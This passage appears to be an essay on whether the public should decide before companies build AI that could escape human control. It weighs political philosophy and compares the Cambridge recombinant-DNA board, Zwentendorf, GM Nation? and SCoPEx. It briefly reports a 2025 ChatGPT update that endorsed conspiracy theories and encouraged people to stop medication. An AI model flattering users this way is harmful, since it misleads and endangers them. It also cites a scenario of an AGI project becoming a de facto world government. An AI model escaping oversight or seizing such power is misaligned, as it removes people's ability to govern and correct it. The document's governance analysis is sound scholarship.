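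Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, draw on Pettit's idea that citizens should be able to challenge political decisions through bodies such as courts and ombudsmen. They want decisions by AI companies to be open to similar challenges. Several of these companies have consulted the public, but a company that runs a consultation chooses the participants and the questions, and can ignore the answers. Cohen and Suzor think outsiders also need ways to object that are outside the company's control.

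To challenge a decision, people have to know the reasons for it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises John Rawls's theory that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons accessible to all of them. "Our tests found the risk acceptable" is not an accessible reason if the tests are secret. Neither is "God wants us to build superintelligence", because only believers could accept it.

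Stone and Mittelstadt warn against applying Rawls's demand for public reasons too broadly. Rawls limited it to constitutional fundamentals because reasonable people disagree about more detailed questions. For example, public reasons probably cannot settle how many false alarms are acceptable from a monitoring system. But few questions are more fundamental to a constitution than whether people will go on governing themselves, so Rawls's demand arguably covers the decision to risk superintelligence, even though it leaves out most decisions about AI.

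### A choice made together

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that the public should first decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the companies' main goal, at all. They define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They complain that public debate has been about guardrails, which are rules to make AGI safer on the assumption that it is coming. They write that whatever future people get should be one "that we have consciously chosen together". They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline a technology.

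Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company can ask thousands of people how its chatbot should behave without asking whether it should train the next one. They expect the investors who put in billions of dollars to decide that question, however the company is structured.

The essay calls it "self-evidently undemocratic" to let private companies pursue AGI unilaterally, but this is not self-evident, since nobody voted on the shipping container or the internet, and both transformed societies. Its better argument is that a system that outperformed people at all cognitive tasks would probably also be better at governing, so people would be tempted to let it make and enforce rules, and then set priorities. If so, the decision to build AGI is partly a decision about who will govern.

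The public could reasonably wait to vote until a ministry proposes to hand a power to an AI system, rather than voting years earlier when a company trains a model, provided that voters would still be free to refuse. If competition between countries made refusal ruinous, or if nobody could switch the system off, the last free choice would come much earlier.

### Freedom to innovate

In a free society people may generally do what the law does not forbid. The Wright brothers, for example, did not ask the voters of North Carolina for permission to fly. Inventors need this freedom more than most people, because a majority may dislike an idea until they see it work. Established companies would also use any prior vote to block their rivals. On this view, society should let people experiment and correct the mistakes afterwards.

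Correcting problems after release sometimes works well with AI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue for systematic public reporting of problems after release. OpenAI had not spotted the fault before release, and a legislature probably wouldn't have either.

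OpenAI could correct its chatbot update because users were able to complain and the company was able to withdraw it. Neither may be possible after a loss of control. People who disliked the update could also switch to another chatbot, but nobody can opt out of a global risk. The case for free innovation is strong when customers choose a product and mistakes can be reversed. Most uses of AI meet both conditions, so they need no prior vote.

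Owning an AI model does not give a company the right to endanger other people with it, although some libertarians would say that a company may do what it likes with its own model. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, gives them a different reply, that AI systems often depend on open-source code, public subsidies, the work of people other than their owners and sometimes unjustly acquired data. But nearly every modern product owes something to public research, so this reply would weaken ownership claims over far more than AI. Access to a technology also does not give people a say in how it is governed. In the 1950s American parents could buy their children the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, which contained real uranium, but buying it did not give them a say in nuclear policy. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues recall the kit in *What’s Democratic About ‘Democratizing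 AI’?*, where they argue that AI companies talk about democracy without working out how people could govern the technology collectively.

Normally an inventor may proceed until someone shows that the invention is harmful. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) would reverse this for AGI, because the possible harms are existential, and require developers to show that they can manage the risks. A developer that met this burden could proceed, so the requirement is not a ban. But it would achieve little if the developer also judged whether it had met the burden.

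### Silence as permission

Elected legislatures seem to be the obvious bodies to decide whether companies may deploy AI that could escape human control, and their choice not to intervene may already count as permission. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly, so critics who demand a special vote are asking for the decision to be made again because they dislike the first one.

Stone and Mittelstadt accept part of this reasoning. Much private power needs no new authorisation, because existing law already provides it. For example, companies may hire and fire people within limits a legislature has set.

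When the chair of a meeting asks "Any objections?", silence counts as agreement only if the members are present, understand the proposal and have time to speak. A legislature that does not know an AI model exists cannot approve its internal use by saying nothing. Silence may also result from deadlock, when a majority wants to act but cannot agree on a bill or get one past a veto. Legislators come much closer to giving permission if they examine a proposal to restrict a dangerous system and vote it down than if they never vote.

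Existing law may not authorise a company to deploy AI that could escape human control. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that when a technology gives someone a new kind of power, or gives an old power to someone new, the change needs its own authorisation. Company law allowed OpenAI to sell software, but it is hard to believe that the legislators who wrote it also meant to let a company risk ending human self-government.

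In ordinary politics, a legislature's silence does less damage because the next legislature can still act. A later legislature can't undo irreversible harm, so silence should count less as consent the harder the harm is to undo.

### Expertise and overload

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that ignorant voters wrong their fellow citizens in the same way that a jury wrongs a defendant by convicting him of murder without listening to the evidence. On his view, people have a right to have high-stakes decisions about them made competently and in good faith. Most voters know little about politics and even less about machine learning. If the future of humanity depends on a decision about AI, their ignorance looks like a strong reason not to let them make it.

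Stone and Mittelstadt's first answer is that expertise does not create a right to rule, as the example of the man who is good with money shows. They admit this will not persuade anyone worried about bad decisions, so they also propose a division of labour. In insurance, for example, a legislature decides who may sell policies and on what conditions, and insurers calculate the premiums. For AI, elected bodies could decide how much risk is tolerable and who must approve it, while engineers decide how to test the model.

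Estimating the risk and deciding whether to accept it cannot be fully separated, because nobody can choose sensibly between a 1 per cent risk and a 10 per cent risk without some idea of where the numbers came from. But experts cannot settle the matter among themselves, because even if they came to agree on the odds, they could not determine from their expertise whether cures for cancer were worth the risk.

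Brennan's principle is also a reason not to let the companies decide. A judge who owned shares in the defendant's business would have to withdraw from the case, however well she knew the law. AI executives know a lot about AI, but they stand to gain money and fame from going ahead. The jury example therefore supports giving the decision to people who are both informed and impartial. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* also discusses the theory of Hélène Landemore, who argues that diverse groups who deliberate together can outperform individual experts. If she is right, the people deciding need not be experts, though they would need to hear from them.

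In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) objects to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that it answers no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses up resources in a way that leads to injustice. He also thinks it creates moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. The resource problem would arise, for example, if every hospital had to hold public meetings about every piece of software, because retired people with strong opinions would attend more often than nurses who work night shifts.

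Himmelreich's criticism is persuasive against proposals such as Mushkani, Berard and colleagues' *The Right to AI* (2025), which would have communities help shape the objectives, data practices, risk thresholds and ethical principles of AI systems. It has less force against a public decision on a few very dangerous steps, such as training a model beyond a stated level of capability. His own remedy is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and an agency with a clear mandate from an elected legislature could make such decisions without mass participation.

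His claim about legitimacy is harder to accept. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he argues that AI creates no new need for legitimacy because governments use it within systems that are already coercive. They reply that AI changes who exercises power or how they exercise it, even if the total amount of coercion stays the same. With frontier AI, much of the risk also comes from companies outside those systems, so their legitimacy does not cover it. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further and reject eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions.

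### Does a government need more authority than a company?

Officials in a constitutional state may do only what the law empowers them to do, while a private person may do anything the law does not forbid. This suggests that governments need more authorisation than private actors do. People also have to deal with the tax office, whereas they can choose not to buy a company's chatbot.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that a public body should need specific permission in legislation to use a predictive AI system, in proportion to the impact of the use, and should not acquire the system as if it were word-processing software. He also argues that the public should know the system exists and that an authority independent of the executive should supervise it. His model for this authority comes from Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China, who wanted a separate branch of government to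 audit and censure officials, like the Control Yuan that Taiwan still has.

COMPAS, a risk-assessment program for American courts, shows why a specific law may be necessary. When judges began using it to help decide whom to detain before trial, its private maker, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions about people's liberty that the law had assigned to judges. Defendants could not choose a court that did not use the program.

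Another argument is that companies need more authorisation than governments do, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research group Forethought, considers a scenario in which the first AGI project improves its own systems so quickly that it becomes a de facto world government. If a company led the project, its chief executive or largest shareholders might end up ruling everyone. The paper concludes that this scenario makes a government-led project more desirable, though not necessarily best overall.

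Both arguments are right, but about different cases. An agency that uses simple software to cut off people's benefits needs legal authority, even if the software could never escape human control. Training a possible superintelligence requires public authority, even though the company doing it gives nobody orders. A ministry that uses an ordinary chatbot to summarise letters needs little of either. An army that puts a frontier model in charge of weapons needs both, because it exercises the state's power to kill and may also create a risk for the whole world.

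A government has no right to give away some kinds of authority. Goodin argues that a people may transfer its sovereignty to another body, as members of the European Union have partly done, only if that body responds democratically to the people's wishes. A parliament could therefore let an AI system set bus timetables, since it could take the power back, but it could not legitimately give final authority to a system that nobody could overrule.

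### One country's vote and everyone's risk

The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. If Congress unanimously approved an American company's plan to build superintelligence, the other 96 per cent would still have had no say. Philosophers call the question of who belongs in the electorate the boundary problem. Voting cannot solve it, because someone must first decide who may vote.

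Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote. Fung objects that such a large electorate would leave each person with almost no influence. He draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who observed that citizens can take a large part in a small community's decisions, but that those decisions often matter little. For example, a village of 500 people that lets everyone speak still cannot regulate OpenAI. Fung would let people belong to many overlapping groups, each with influence over the organisations that affect its members. This works for a factory and the towns around it. When the risk is global, the affected group is again the whole world, although people could act through their governments instead of in one global vote.

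Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept global democracy. It also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. It adds that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while including the rest of the world increases it only about a further tenfold.

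That calculation makes sense for assessing the diversity of moral views behind the project, but it doesn't justify letting Americans and Europeans risk a Nigerian's life. Forethought proposes offering countries outside the coalition large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but promising benefits would compensate those countries without giving them a say in the decision.

A treaty would give more governments a chance to refuse deployment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. The paper acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up some benefits of AI and might make authoritarian abuses easier. Many governments do not represent their people, so even a treaty that every state signed would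 fall short of democratic consent.

The boundary problem also applies to a ban. If the United States and China agreed to one, they would be deciding for a patient in Brazil who might otherwise have lived long enough for a cure. A later generation could lift the ban, but not in time to help the patient.

Future people pose the same problem, because they cannot vote today. Goodin doubts that their ancestors can represent them for long. If each person has two children and a new generation arrives every 30 years, someone alive now will have 1,024 descendants in the generation born 300 years from now. (Goodin gives the figure as 256, which understates his point.) Nobody can care about that many people as a parent does. He suggests legal duties to future people, perhaps enforced by a commissioner, and argues that today's majority has no democratic right to abolish these protections.

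Goodin thinks a sovereign people may not bind its successors, because the reasons for letting it govern itself apply equally to them. This makes more sense as a ban on destroying later generations' power to choose at all. Taken literally, it would forbid almost everything, because every generation leaves the next one debts and pollution. For lesser but still momentous decisions, such as changes to a constitution, Goodin favours requiring more than a simple majority. A bare majority in one country would therefore be a weak basis for imposing an irreversible risk on everyone.

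Even weak authority has some value. Stone and Mittelstadt treat democratic legitimacy as a matter of degree, because no real democracy gives its citizens perfectly equal influence. A decision by an elected legislature after open debate would be more legitimate than one by a company's board, though neither would represent the world.

### A three-part standard

These arguments support requiring a public decision only when a step would expose people who cannot opt out to a serious risk of irreversible harm. Either the developer's own risk estimate or a credible outside estimate can trigger the requirement, because otherwise a company could avoid it by declaring its models safe. If the danger begins with training or internal use, the public decision has to come before that step, not just before release. The decision must then meet tests of information, deliberation and contestability, and an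 outsider should be able to check from the record whether it meets each one.

A developer passes the information test if citizens can learn its own risk estimate, and the basis for it, before the decision. Amodei's estimate in a 2023 interview showed how worried he was, but not how much any particular model added to the danger. To pass, a developer would have to publish an estimate for the step it was about to take, along with the evidence and the main disagreements, early enough for people to respond. If it honestly could not produce a number, it could say so and explain why.

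The developer could withhold details that would help thieves or terrorists, if an independent reviewer agreed, but it should not be able to hide the existence of a dangerous system. Bogiatzis-Gibbons rejects such "deep secrets" even for government surveillance, because citizens cannot question something they don't know exists.

Rawls and Pettit both give reasons to keep this test strict. Someone who believes in free innovation might require disclosure only to customers, while Brennan's view could justify telling only qualified experts. If only people subject to a rule need a vote, a company might owe outsiders no explanation until the state became involved.

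**Deliberation** requires a representative body to weigh the decision with enough time and balanced advice. The body could be a legislature, an agency with a clear mandate from one, or a citizens' assembly given authority by one. The record should show who chose the expert witnesses, whether critics of the project testified, and whether the body could have said no. A hearing held after training would fail this test if the danger lay in the training.

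An advisory panel would not be enough by itself. A deliberative poll, for example, surveys a representative sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that such a poll shows what the public would think if it were better informed, not what it has decided. The results can guide a legislature's vote but cannot replace it.

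Many theorists would change this test. Brennan would care more about whether the body was competent than whether it was representative. People who think democracy requires only elections would accept an ordinary parliamentary vote, even a hurried one. Mushkani and colleagues would want affected communities to have real power, and Goodin would object to any body that represented only one country. Anyone who thinks a legislature can give permission by staying silent would drop the test.

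A decision is contestable if an outsider could have stopped or reversed it. It should be possible to name the court, regulator or other body that had this power, and who could bring a case before it. The company's own safety committee does not count. The power to order a product's withdrawal may be enough when the harm is reversible, but when it is irreversible, the outsider must be able to act before the decision takes effect.

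Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions that make such power usable. People need to be able to organise, since a lone objector rarely has the money or expertise to challenge a large company. Powers have to be separate, so that the company does not judge complaints against itself. Critics also need information from independent sources, because a right to sue would mean little if only OpenAI knew what its model could do.

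An objector under this test has to persuade a third party and may lose, so the test does not bring back the individual veto. Pettit probably considers it the most important of the three. Some democrats would weaken it because they fear that unelected judges could overrule a legislature. They might accept a court that could only delay a decision and send it back for another vote. A libertarian might prefer to let victims sue for damages afterwards, but that remedy works only if victims and courts survive. Goodin's principle would make the test stricter by letting foreigners object too, because a farmer in Malawi has as much at stake as a voter in California.

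## How earlier dangerous technologies were decided

Outsiders could not challenge the decision to test the first atomic bomb because they did not know about it. Some of the project's physicists had worried since 1942 that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away, the reaction would spread and burn up the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose heat too quickly for this to happen, and the US Army exploded the bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity.

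Häggström calls the Trinity nuclear test the one striking precedent for risking everything on the planet. Three physicists wrote a report on the danger that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. The report is dated 1946, a year after the test. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, but also called for more research.

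OpenAI published its doubts, although only when it released the model. After the Trinity test, by contrast, the Army told New Mexicans that an ammunition store had blown up, and they learned the truth three weeks later, after the bombing of Hiroshima. There was a real reason for secrecy in wartime, since a public debate would have revealed the bomb to Japan. But secrecy also meant that the people who checked the calculation worked for the project that wanted to run the test.

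### Scientists write their own rules

Biologists were more open about a possible hazard in the 1970s. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and some feared they might create a new disease by accident. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to put off the experiments that worried them most. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss how to resume. According to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025), most were American scientists and 16 were journalists.

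The participants mostly took for granted that the research should go ahead, and discussed the conditions for it. They decided to match the precautions to the danger. The resulting scheme had four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was little more than an ordinary laboratory, to P4, which required airlocks and showers. It also had biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to research the NIH funded, so private companies could ignore them.

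The Conversation argues that if the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA had consulted a wider public, the agenda would probably also have included the cost of future treatments and access to them. That is hard to verify. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) makes the stronger criticism that scientific self-regulation of this kind may win public acquiescence for a while but ultimately breeds distrust. Distrust emerged in Cambridge, Massachusetts, less than 18 months after the conference.

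### Cambridge finds out

Cambridge is a small, crowded city that contains both Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In February 1976 Harvard used a classified advertisement in a local newspaper to announce a public meeting about a new laboratory. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the dispute and its aftermath, the advertisement described plans to "renovate" space for research on cells, viruses and plasmids, but did not mention recombinant DNA. Hardly anyone came to the meeting, and the city manager saw no reason to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue.

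Several Harvard biologists thought the planned P3 laboratory was unsafe, and scientists who shared their worry invited a city councillor to watch an internal review. On 8 June the weekly *Boston Phoenix* put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Harvard had technically informed the public months earlier, but people found out what the laboratory was for only because insiders disagreed and a journalist wrote about it.

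In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called hearings for 23 June and 7 July on Harvard's recombinant DNA experiments, and demanded to know whether they carried "zero risk of danger". Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist whose work was at stake, replied that no such experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. David Clem, a councillor, asked him what he would do if he did produce one. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) replays much of this testimony.

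Clem soon decided that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how the safety guidelines had been made. He asked a scientist from the NIH whether she believed in civilian control of the military, and explained that people with a vested interest in an activity should not also regulate it. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, compared the guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. A layman cannot easily check a claim about bacterial genetics, but he can see who made it and what they stand to gain.

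The hearings were not entirely balanced. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that wanted a national moratorium, complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers for both sides. Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA work in the city for two years. Ptashne answered that this would stop almost every experiment in his department, including many that nobody considered dangerous.

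The council passed a three-month moratorium by five votes to four and later extended it. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the source for that count, reports that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, while Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work. The magazine is probably right, because Science for the People was complaining at the time that less restricted experiments at Harvard and MIT were continuing.

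### Nine residents and a technical question

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council dated 6 August, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the disagreement was among scientists and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find any who knew the subject and had not already made up their minds.

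Sullivan instead chose residents, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor who ran a business, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, and an infectious disease doctor. He picked them himself rather than by lot, as a modern citizens' assembly would, so a less fair-minded manager could have chosen people who would give him the answer he wanted. One member, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People.

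The board had to decide whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. It could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, request laboratory plans and reports from the two universities' own safety committees, and answer questions from residents. It could only advise the city's health commissioner, and the council kept the final decision.

The members met twice a week for about four months. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Scheffler writes that they called themselves a citizens' court and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. This put the burden of proof on the researchers, but was more realistic than Vellucci's demand for zero risk.

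In December the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required, including the use of an especially weakened strain of bacteria in all P3 experiments. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought these precautions would have been enough even for P4 work. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed it, said the board had shown "sober judgement". Dalton reported at the time in *DNA, Eventually* that both men praised the board. Wald's praise is better evidence that the process was fair, because the board had decided against him.

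The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, said that its safeguards came from the reports of other groups, and that the rule about weakened bacteria originated in a study at the University of Michigan. The members contributed by choosing among expert proposals without the pressures that a scientist would feel. They wrote in their report that the fear of losing research money or talented colleagues "was never an issue in the deliberations".

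The council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none, with even Vellucci in favour. It applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it, and banned the most hazardous class of experiments. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. A new city committee would inspect them. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of 200 dollars a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

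Cambridge did well on two parts of the three-part standard for a public decision, deliberation and contestability, because the board heard both sides and the council could have said no. Harvard's classified advertisement fell far short on the third part, information, and only the leak made up for it. People in Boston and Somerville, a short walk away, had no vote.

### Living with the conditions

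The decision disrupted some research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his university that Cambridge forbade work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere while they waited for their laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who feared the city's rules would slow him down, did important cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare research centre.

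Fears about recombinant DNA research faded quickly. Tests at a P4 laboratory in Maryland produced reassuring results, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines so far that Harvard no longer needed its special laboratory and turned the space into offices, according to Distillations. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to regulate the research nationally, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed.

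Cambridge's oversight nearly disappeared as well. By 1979 its committee had lost so many members that it could not legally enforce the rules. A year later Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory, and the city discovered it had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. The universities still had to follow the NIH guidelines, but for about two years a private laboratory could have opened in Cambridge with no binding rules.

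Biogen wanted clear rules and helped the city rewrite its existing ones. The reconvened review board found that many of the buildings near the proposed site were served by wooden sewer pipes, which were more than a century old and known for leaking into basements. Expertise in molecular biology would not have revealed the state of the pipes. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer. In June 1982, a year after the new ordinance passed, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from the drains. The company said the organism was not dangerous.

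Sam Lipson, the city official in charge of environmental health, argues that the rules attracted companies. In *The Cambridge Model* (2003), he writes that Biogen's managers saw the established review process as part of the city's appeal. Lipson helps run that process, so he is not neutral, but Scheffler found support for his account in Biogen's internal papers. They describe Cambridge as preferable because "the battle" had already been fought there, while the surrounding towns were still unpredictable. Somerville, one of those towns, had no ordinance. When another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to open there in 1981, 200 worried residents came to a meeting and the city would not issue a permit. The firm eventually moved to Cambridge.

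However, the same papers say that closeness to Harvard and MIT was of "key importance", and the industry at first grew faster in California, where the rules were looser. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that strict public conditions did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city, and that nobody has linked recombinant DNA research to a public health crisis anywhere.

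That safety record is stronger evidence that the research was safe than that the board judged it well. If the experiments were never very dangerous, almost any panel that allowed them would look wise today. We do not know whether nine residents would have recognised a real catastrophe in time. A public body can also answer its assigned question carefully and miss a more important one. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the beginning, thinks the debate exaggerated the danger of accidents and ignored the danger that someone might deliberately make a weapon. The board also set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as beyond its remit.

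### A power station that never opened

Austrians reached the opposite decision from the people of Cambridge. Their government had built the country's first nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna. By 1978 it was finished and had its fuel. Opposition had grown during construction. In 1976 the government began a series of public debates between scientists who supported nuclear power and scientists who opposed it, hoping to calm the public, but the debates mostly gave the opponents a bigger audience.

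In July 1978 Austria's parliament passed a law to start the Zwentendorf reactor, and the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, put it to a binding referendum. On 5 November 50.5 per cent voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. Turnout was about 64 per cent. In December parliament banned nuclear power stations unless a further referendum allowed them, and Zwentendorf never produced nuclear electricity.

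The voters' reasons are less clear. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave people who disliked him a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. The main opposition party had supported nuclear power for years and then campaigned against this plant. Kreisky stayed on, and in May 1979 he won the largest majority of his career. The result was so close that voters who wanted to get rid of him may have decided the future of nuclear power in Austria. A yes-or-no vote cannot separate opposition to Kreisky from opposition to the plant, whereas the Cambridge board could say exactly which experiments it would allow and why.

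The vote also came after the state had spent billions of schillings on the plant, most of which a vote before construction would have saved. Voters could still reject the plant safely because a reactor that has never run is not yet dangerous, unlike an AI system that becomes dangerous during training.

Austria's referendum spared the country the risk from its own nuclear plant, but Austrians could not vote on reactors in other countries. In 2000 the Czech Republic started up a nuclear power station at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border, despite years of Austrian protests.

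### The people who turned up

Britain tried to consult the public on genetically modified (GM) crops as a whole in 2003, before farmers had begun to grow them commercially. An official advisory commission had recommended a national debate, which the government funded and an independent board ran. The main phase of the debate, called "GM Nation?", lasted from 3 June to 18 July and included more than 600 local meetings. Anyone could attend a meeting and fill in a questionnaire there or online.

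About 37,000 people returned feedback forms in GM Nation?, Britain's 2003 public debate on GM crops. More than half said that they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and only about 2 per cent found them acceptable in all circumstances. These figures may overstate public opposition, because most people who choose to take part in a debate on GM crops already have strong opinions about them.

The organisers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 members of the general public, leaving out anyone already active in the dispute, and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, with two weeks in between to read and talk about the subject. At first the participants were much less hostile to GM crops than the people who had filled in the questionnaires, and many were undecided. As they learned more, they became readier to accept that GM crops might help medicine or poor countries,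 but also more worried about the risks and more doubtful about the motives of companies and government.

A separate opinion survey soon afterwards found about 36 per cent of people against GM food, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent neither for nor against. Ministers relying on an open consultation would have concluded that the country had made up its mind, when the largest group had not. The organisers' small recruited groups were too few to measure national opinion precisely. They differed greatly from the volunteers in how strongly they felt, but they grew more cautious and moved towards the volunteers after learning about the subject. That shift makes it hard to dismiss the questionnaires as the work of activists alone.

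The public had no power to decide. Ministers had promised only to take account of the debate, and they were also waiting for the results of large field trials on how GM crops affected wildlife, which came out after the debate had ended. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban. It refused GM beet and oilseed rape because the trials suggested that the way farmers would grow them would harm wildlife, and it approved one variety of GM maize under conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got most of what they wanted that year, but it is impossible to say how much the debate contributed.

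### A balloon over Sápmi

SCoPEx, a Harvard project, was meant to test a small part of a technique for cooling the planet. The scientists planned to send a balloon up about 20 kilometres, release up to two kilograms of a mineral dust such as chalk, and measure how the particles behaved. The direct physical danger was negligible. Opponents worried that the research might lead to spraying millions of tonnes of particles, which would affect the whole world.

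Harvard appointed an advisory committee in 2019. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would test only the equipment and release no particles. Kiruna lies in Sápmi, the homeland of the Indigenous Sami people. On 24 February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents Sami organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee. They objected to the technique itself and pointed out that the project had arranged the flight without talking to the Sami, the Swedish government or the Swedish public.

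Five weeks later the committee recommended postponing the flight until the project had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the lead scientist was no longer pursuing the experiment.

The Saami Council had no legal veto. Its letter worked because Harvard had set up a committee that could advise delay, and because both the university and a state-owned space company cared about their reputations. A company with more money and less to lose from bad publicity could have flown its balloon somewhere else. The objectors exposed a real failure to consult, but they could not speak for everyone with a stake in the decision. A letter from four organisations stopped a harmless equipment test, and nobody asked Swedes in general or people in hotter countries who might one day want the technique.

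### Months to decide, months between models

AI developers often release new models faster than a public body can finish an inquiry. OpenAI's releases in the second half of 2025 are an example.

| Process | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx: objectors' letter to postponement | February to March 2021 | 5 weeks |
| GM Nation?: open phase of the debate | June to July 2003 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.1 in between | August to December 2025 | 4 months |
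| Zwentendorf: law to referendum | July to November 1978 | 4 months |
| Cambridge: appointment of the board to its report | August to December 1976 | 4½ months |
| Cambridge: first hearing to ordinance | June 1976 to February 1977 | 7½ months |
| GM Nation?: announcement to government decision | July 2002 to March 2004 | 20 months |

If the Cambridge board had started work on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, the company would have replaced the model twice before the board reported. Some of this slowness is avoidable. The board met twice a week, so its 100 hours of testimony and deliberation, equal to two and a half working weeks, took more than four months. A full-time panel could have finished within a month, although witnesses would have had less time to prepare and members less time to think.

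Cambridge's council also decided once which classes of research to allow and on what conditions, then left individual laboratories to a standing committee rather than holding a new inquiry for every experiment. That committee could act quickly. When the company Repligen presented its new laboratory in December 1985 and asked for approval by 23 January, the committee scheduled the final inspection for 21 January. An AI regulator could work similarly, with a long public process to decide which capabilities are acceptable and a short check of each model against that decision. The public decision would need revisiting when models did something nobody had foreseen, as Cambridge revised its ordinance when companies wanted to grow bacteria in much larger volumes.

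Even with a faster timetable, the comparison would be limited, because these five cases are famous partly for how they turned out. Distillations counts nine American cities and towns that had considered limiting or banning recombinant DNA research by 1979, but only one is widely remembered. Cases chosen with hindsight can prove that ordinary people are able to make such decisions and sometimes say yes, but they cannot show how often people get them right.

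Most of the cases also concerned something in a particular place. A Harvard official pointed out in 1976 that if a dangerous organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". Cambridge could still act because the laboratory needed space inside the city, and Massachusetts law let the city remove threats to public health. The council's authority covered only work done in the city, so Gilbert avoided it by taking his experiments to England. An AI company whose model runs in several data centres could move its work without its staff having to travel.

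## What opinion polls, product use and elections show

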